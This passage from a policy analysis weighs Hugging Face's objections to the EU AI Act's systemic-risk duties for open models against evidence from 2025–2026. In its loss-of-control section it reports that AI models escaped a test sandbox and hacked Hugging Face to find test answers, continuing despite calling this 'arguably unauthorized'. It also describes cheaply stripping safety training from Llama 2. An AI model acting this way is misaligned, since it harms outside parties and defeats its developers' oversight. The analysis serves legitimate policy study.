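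Hugging Face had reasons for the second claim. A compulsory test with no sound method can create false confidence, and it takes staff away from harms that are better understood. It also lets companies define the risk, run the test and judge the result. These are serious drawbacks, but the case for waiting also depends on how severe the harm could be and how quickly models might become capable of it. A two-year delay makes sense only if little is likely to change in that time.

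*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 safety measures, and they judged a broad range of them effective and technically feasible. The measures that stood out were sharing reports of safety incidents and security information, having third parties audit models before deployment, and assessing risks before deployment. The survey recorded opinions and did not test whether the measures work. Still, it suggests that experts can agree on useful precautions before they agree on how to measure a risk. Their backing for third-party audits also supports Hugging Face's call for independent scrutiny.

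If the Code had adopted the fallback when it was published in July 2025, the three risks would have stayed optional until about mid-2027, and so would still have been optional when the 2026 evidence appeared.

### Biology

The study that Hugging Face quoted in 2025 concluded that language models and specialised biological tools "do not pose an immediate risk". Later evidence on 2025 models mostly supports this conclusion. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

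The trial also shows that researchers can measure at least part of this risk. It was far beyond the means of a small developer, but one research group can run such a trial and everyone else can use the result. The Code lets providers draw on published literature, although they must still evaluate their own model. However, a result about novices using mid-2025 models provides little evidence about trained biologists or later models.

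By September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower biological risk threshold, which concerns help with known types of chemical or biological weapon (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic judged in November that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

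Hugging Face could fairly point out that a company set these thresholds and decided when its own models had reached them. Mowshowitz's doubt also supports Hugging Face's complaint about measurement. But the risk no longer looks as distant as it did in March 2025, and under the fallback, assessing it would still be voluntary. The study that Hugging Face quoted called for more rigorous work on how future models could increase the risk, so it is an awkward basis for making that work optional.

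### Persuasion

Hugging Face's doubts about manipulation have held up better. It argued in 2024 that persuasion depends too much on context for anyone to evaluate or reduce it at the model level. Two 2026 studies support different claims in the debate.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study shows that researchers can measure AI's persuasive ability against a demanding human standard.

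In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks their views had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

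The Code's definition singles out influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect, but in this experiment covert influence had the weaker effect. A test of what a model can do in open debate might therefore greatly overstate what it would do in a hidden campaign, which fits Hugging Face's point about context. A shift of one point across millions of users could still matter in a close vote, but the experiment concerned one economic policy and did not measure votes.

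The final definition partly answers the complaint that developers could define "harmful" and "manipulation" to suit themselves, since it specifies the targets and the means. However, it leaves unclear where ordinary persuasion becomes "strategic distortion". A temporary place on an optional list is easier to defend for manipulation than for the other two disputed risks.

### Loss of control and the July 2026 incident

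Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. It had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the public models on its platform, and did not yet know whose model was responsible.

Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. The models got out and, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, broke into its systems to look for the answers to the test.

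OpenAI published a fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). It attributed most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. At least one passage in the models' reasoning text described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", but the activity continued. OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion only on 20 July, after Hugging Face made it public. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

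The incident fits part of the Code's definition of loss of control. For several days OpenAI was not reliably directing its models. It could still shut them down because, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, their weights never left the company's own computers. OpenAI stopped the test runs and later deactivated the research model, so the loss of control was real but temporary and limited. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, called the incident "clear evidence" that society does not know how to build such agents fully safely.

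Klonick (2026) drew a different lesson in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, arguing that the important point was that self-serving hype steers regulators towards the wrong fixes, rather than that AI had gone rogue. Some facts support this scepticism, since OpenAI had given the models a hacking task and weakened their safeguards. Those choices help to explain the incident, but attacking an outside company was still not part of the task.

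Hugging Face had made a similar complaint about hype in 2025. It gave little weight to the research behind the loss-of-control category because most of that research came from companies that profit from making their models look powerful, and outsiders could not inspect the systems. That objection is much weaker here because Hugging Face had its own record of more than 17,000 events from the intrusion, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated the models' behaviour.

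The incident bears on whether loss of control is real enough to assess, and it makes Hugging Face's description of that risk as near science fiction less convincing. It does not show that the Code would have prevented anything. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, and a research model that its developer never means to release might not reach that point. The incident also does not show that open models are more dangerous, since both models belonged to a closed developer.

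An argument about openness still followed the attack. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to build open tools for cyber defence. They drew on the experience of Hugging Face, whose staff had tried to analyse the attack with closed commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, instead. This is a good reason for defenders to have access to capable open models, but it has no direct bearing on which risks the developers of those models should assess.

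Hugging Face's public response emphasised transparency. The company wrote in its disclosure that autonomous AI-driven attacks were "no longer theoretical", and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that no company working in secret would solve AI safety. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also asked OpenAI for the full records of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. The request for records was consistent with Hugging Face's position on the Code, which was that developers should give independent researchers more information.

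In Central Florida Public Media's *AI executive calls OpenAI hacking event a wake-up call for the industry* (2026), Thomas Wolf, the company's co-founder and chief science officer, called for closer monitoring of the most advanced systems and said that the tools for it already exist. He did not return to the 2025 remark. But if those tools do exist, developers can take recognisable precautions against loss of control, which undercuts the earlier claim that nobody could show due diligence. Such monitoring works best while a model runs on its developer's own computers, because a developer who publishes the weights cannot watch every copy.

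## Open models powerful enough to count as a systemic risk

Open-source developers lose their exemption under the AI Act when their model is classed as a systemic risk. They then face the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models, so Hugging Face's worry about small developers is most serious for these models. But the case against lighter treatment is also strongest for them, because a developer can do less about any harm a model causes once it is published.

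### Why openness does not excuse a systemic-risk model

The exemption is based on the assumption that open models are already fairly transparent, so extra documentation adds little. Under Recital 104 of the Act, transparency is not a sufficient reason to exempt a systemic-risk model. Letting people inspect such a model does not make it less useful to a hacker.

A company also can't recall model weights once it has published them, whereas it can restrict access to a hosted model the same day it finds a dangerous ability. For this reason, according to Recital 112, early notification is especially valuable when a developer plans an open release.

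The usual safeguards are weak against someone who has a model's weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone can train a downloaded copy further. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities. Filters and usage monitoring do not apply to downloaded copies.

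None of these problems depends on who made the model. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer the same harm whether its developer has twelve employees or thousands.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* does not forbid open release, and some of its safety measures will be easier for open developers to carry out than for closed developers.

| Task under the Code | Effect of publishing the weights |
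|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators access | Easier, since a public download counts as access |
| Protect the weights from theft | The duty ends on publication |
| Make safeguards withstand attempts to remove them | Harder, since attackers can retrain the model |
| Filter requests and answers | Possible only where the developer hosts the model |
| Monitor the model after release | Mostly limited to user reports and public traces, such as forums and known malware |
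| Withdraw a model whose risk becomes unacceptable | Stops official distribution but leaves existing copies |

### The dispute over "5-15 companies"

Hugging Face did not believe the drafters' forecast that "5-15 companies" would be in the systemic-risk tier, because it saw small teams catching up with the leaders. The third draft rarely scaled duties to the provider, which matters a great deal if such teams enter the tier. The company feared a more concentrated industry and less independent research.

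Open weights do help outside research, because they let researchers examine a model's internal workings and repeat an experiment on a version that no company can alter or switch off. *BadLlama*, which provides some of the best evidence about the dangers of open models, depended on open weights.

Whether the tier will exclude small teams depends on what "small" means. SmolLM3's training chips averaged about 2.5 × 10^14 operations per second. At that pace, a model at the upper threshold needs:

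10^25 ÷ (2.5 × 10^14) = 4 × 10^10 chip-seconds ≈ 11 million chip-hours

At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the final training run would cost about $22 million, not counting salaries, data and failed attempts. A company that can raise this much can probably also afford some months of safety evaluation, even if it has few employees. Exclusion is a more realistic threat for public or academic projects that receive computer time as a grant and have no comparable budget for staff.

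The one-third rule for modifications gives teams that build on open work more protection than they had when Hugging Face wrote its comments. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24, more than the main training run of some leading open models took.

The drafters eventually shared part of Hugging Face's concern. The chairs and vice-chairs of the safety working groups, including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, issued a statement alongside the final text. In that statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explained that they had written the chapter assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 providers, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. Although those models could still come from a limited number of companies, the chairs no longer trusted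 the threshold to keep the systemic-risk tier small.

### What leading open models need in compute

Published figures allow a check on how close open developers are to the threshold. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it contains many specialised sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. According to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), it has one trillion parameters but activates 32 billion at a time, and its main training run used 15.5 trillion tokens:

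6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 operations

Using the total parameter count would overstate the compute about thirtyfold. The table applies the same formula to three more open-weight models: DeepSeek-V3, from another Chinese company; Apertus, from the publicly funded Swiss AI Initiative; and Llama 3.1, from Meta. The figures come from the developers' technical reports.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
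|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

These estimates are slightly low because the Act also counts later training and the generation of synthetic data. Llama 3.1 is above the threshold, but its licence is too restrictive for the open-source exemption. That explains why Hugging Face knew of no open-source model in the systemic-risk tier in August 2025.

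DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute. Judged by compute, Llama 3.1 is in the Act's strictest tier, but the stronger V3 is not. The result supports Hugging Face's claim that developers can build leading models without the largest budgets. It also weakens the case for regulating such developers more lightly. If a team can build a highly capable model on a small budget, neither the team's size nor its spending on compute is a good guide to how dangerous the model is.

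Apertus, a non-commercial project with no claim to be at the frontier, has already used almost two-thirds of the compute that would trigger the presumption of systemic risk. If a larger successor crossed that threshold, its developers could still argue that it lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hugging Face suggests this route for very large models built mainly for research.

Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 probably exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that it has 104 billion active parameters, so training would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used only as much data as it did for K2, the main training run would take 9.7 × 10^24 operations, and even modest further training would bring the total above the threshold. Moonshot also reports that K3's scaling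 efficiency is about 2.5 times K2's, so the same number of operations now produces a more capable model.

But K3 may not count as open source under the Act. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes published on Hugging Face, the model's weights have a more restrictive licence than the accompanying code. If that licence fails the Commission's test for open source, Moonshot would have to provide full documentation even if K3 were below the threshold.

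### Designation and proposals for a new threshold

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include size, benchmark results and reach in the EU. A model like DeepSeek-V3 could therefore be subject to the safety duties even if it falls below the threshold.

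The criterion based on registered users fits open models badly. The Act presumes that a model has a high market impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, but people who download weights often don't register with the developer. The Commission would have to rely more on benchmarks or on download counts, and download counts don't show how many people use a model.

The chairs and vice-chairs asked the Commission to consider raising the threshold, giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption, basing the tier partly on capabilities, or announcing that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models. Any of these changes would help small teams whose models are some way behind the leading ones, without requiring the Commission to ask how many people they employ.

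*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned 2025 submission in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed a compute threshold of 10^26. At that level, none of the models in the table would be in the tier automatically, and Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to enter it. The change would solve the problem for projects like Apertus, but it would remove the presumption from the strongest open models. The submission acknowledges that compute thresholds can miss large gains achieved with little compute, and recommends capability tests as an optional alternative. Capability tests seem the better direction, although the submission concedes that benchmarks go out of date quickly and lack common standards.

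### How much danger an open model adds

Defenders of open models often argue that regulators should look at marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that from tools attackers already have. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed comparing open models with existing technology, including search engines and closed models, and taking existing defences into account. They found that research at the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk.

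This argument helps a team whose model is no more capable than others that anyone can download, since blocking the release would prevent little harm. Parts of the Code rest on the same reasoning. For example, a model needs no special protection against theft if a better one is already available for download.

Critics can object that the baseline shifts with each release, so ten successive models might each add only a little risk but together add a great deal. The Code partly guards against this by requiring that a new "safe reference model" has itself gone through the full assessment. A closed model can also be a misleading baseline, because its provider can block requests and suspend accounts. An equally capable open model may greatly help an attacker whom the closed provider would have stopped.

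Marginal risk is therefore a good reason to spare an open model when attackers can already run an equally capable one without supervision. It does not help a developer whose open model is the first to reach that level of capability.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the rise in AI-assisted attacks

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3. To limit misuse, the company removed cyberattack material from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the effect on a hacking test:

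| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro before the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, so Moonshot avoided about one-sixth of the 57.5-point increase over K3 that would otherwise have occurred. Test points do not translate directly into harm, but users who could already download K3 gained a much stronger hacking tool.

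Moonshot also delayed publishing the weights. Maier noted in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the model was at first available only through the company's own services, with the weights promised by 4 November. The Code lists such staged access as a possible safeguard, though a delay of less than two weeks leaves little time to learn from how people use a model. The weights came out on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and by 3 December the model led open-weight models on an independent index.

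The case shows that an open developer can measure a dangerous ability and reduce it before release. This fits Hugging Face's view that cyber offence is the most measurable of the four listed risks. But the reduction may not last. Maier describes K3.1 Pro as built on the same base as K3 and different mainly in its later training, so someone with hacking data could probably train the ability back in.

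Filtering the data before the main training run may give longer-lasting protection. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the relevant text, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Small teams can adopt this kind of method without having to invent it, as Hugging Face hoped they could with safety research.

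A month after the K3.1 Pro announcement, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The centre thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

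Both sides can cite this report. It confirms that criminals use open models, and it shows that existing kinds of attack can become a bigger problem. But the attackers also used resold access, so closing every open model would not stop them. The evidence also does not show that the models involved were powerful enough for the systemic-risk tier. If cheap, smaller models do much of the damage, the safety duties will not address it, however strictly the Commission applies them.

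### Relief for small providers

The final safety chapter gives SMEs, and the somewhat larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps, some relief beyond the help with external evaluations:

- They can put less detail in their report on the model's risks, as far as their size and capacity require.
- A single board member can oversee systemic risk, where a larger company would need a committee or another independent body.
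- The board can review the company's risk management from time to time without an internal audit department.
- They can ask the AI Office for help with monitoring a model after release.

Small providers must still assess all four listed risks and keep the overall risk acceptable. They also have the same deadlines for reporting serious incidents, such as five days after learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code thus adjusts administrative requirements to suit the provider but bases substantive requirements on risk, which is sensible for models that could do the same harm whoever made them.

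But the relief depends on a developer's size, not on whether it is commercial. Under the EU's usual definition, an enterprise is generally not a small or medium-sized enterprise if public bodies control a quarter or more of it. A public project like Apertus might therefore get no relief, although it is the kind of developer Hugging Face wanted to protect.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, and Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that they apply wherever a provider has its headquarters. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the Commission can first request information, then evaluate the model, and finally order the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

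Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million, which could exceed a small firm's annual income. The Commission must set fines proportionately, so a small developer is unlikely to face the maximum. But elsewhere in the Act, SMEs get the lower of the two limits, and Hugging Face could reasonably ask for the same rule here.

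The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their safety duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use. These questions mostly suit closed models, because published weights cannot be stolen and their developer can see only part of how they are used.

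Later enforcement also concentrated on closed developers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies received requests after their agents broke into outside organisations. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. With so few staff, the office has to choose its cases carefully.

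No published account of these requests identifies an open model that the Commission treats as having systemic risk, and Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are the obvious candidates based on the compute estimate, but that estimate does not show that the Commission treats either model this way.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. For an open model, such an order would bind the provider, who could delete the official files and stop offering a hosted version. Platforms might remove other copies, and law-abiding companies in the EU would probably stop using the model, but criminals who already had a copy would keep it.

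The Commission has most influence over an open model before the developer uploads the weights. The two-week notification rule gives it some warning, and under the Code, the provider must also have its safety framework in place at least two weeks before release. But the full report on the model's risks is due only by the day of release. If the provider submits an interim report, the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days, by which time anyone may already have downloaded the model.
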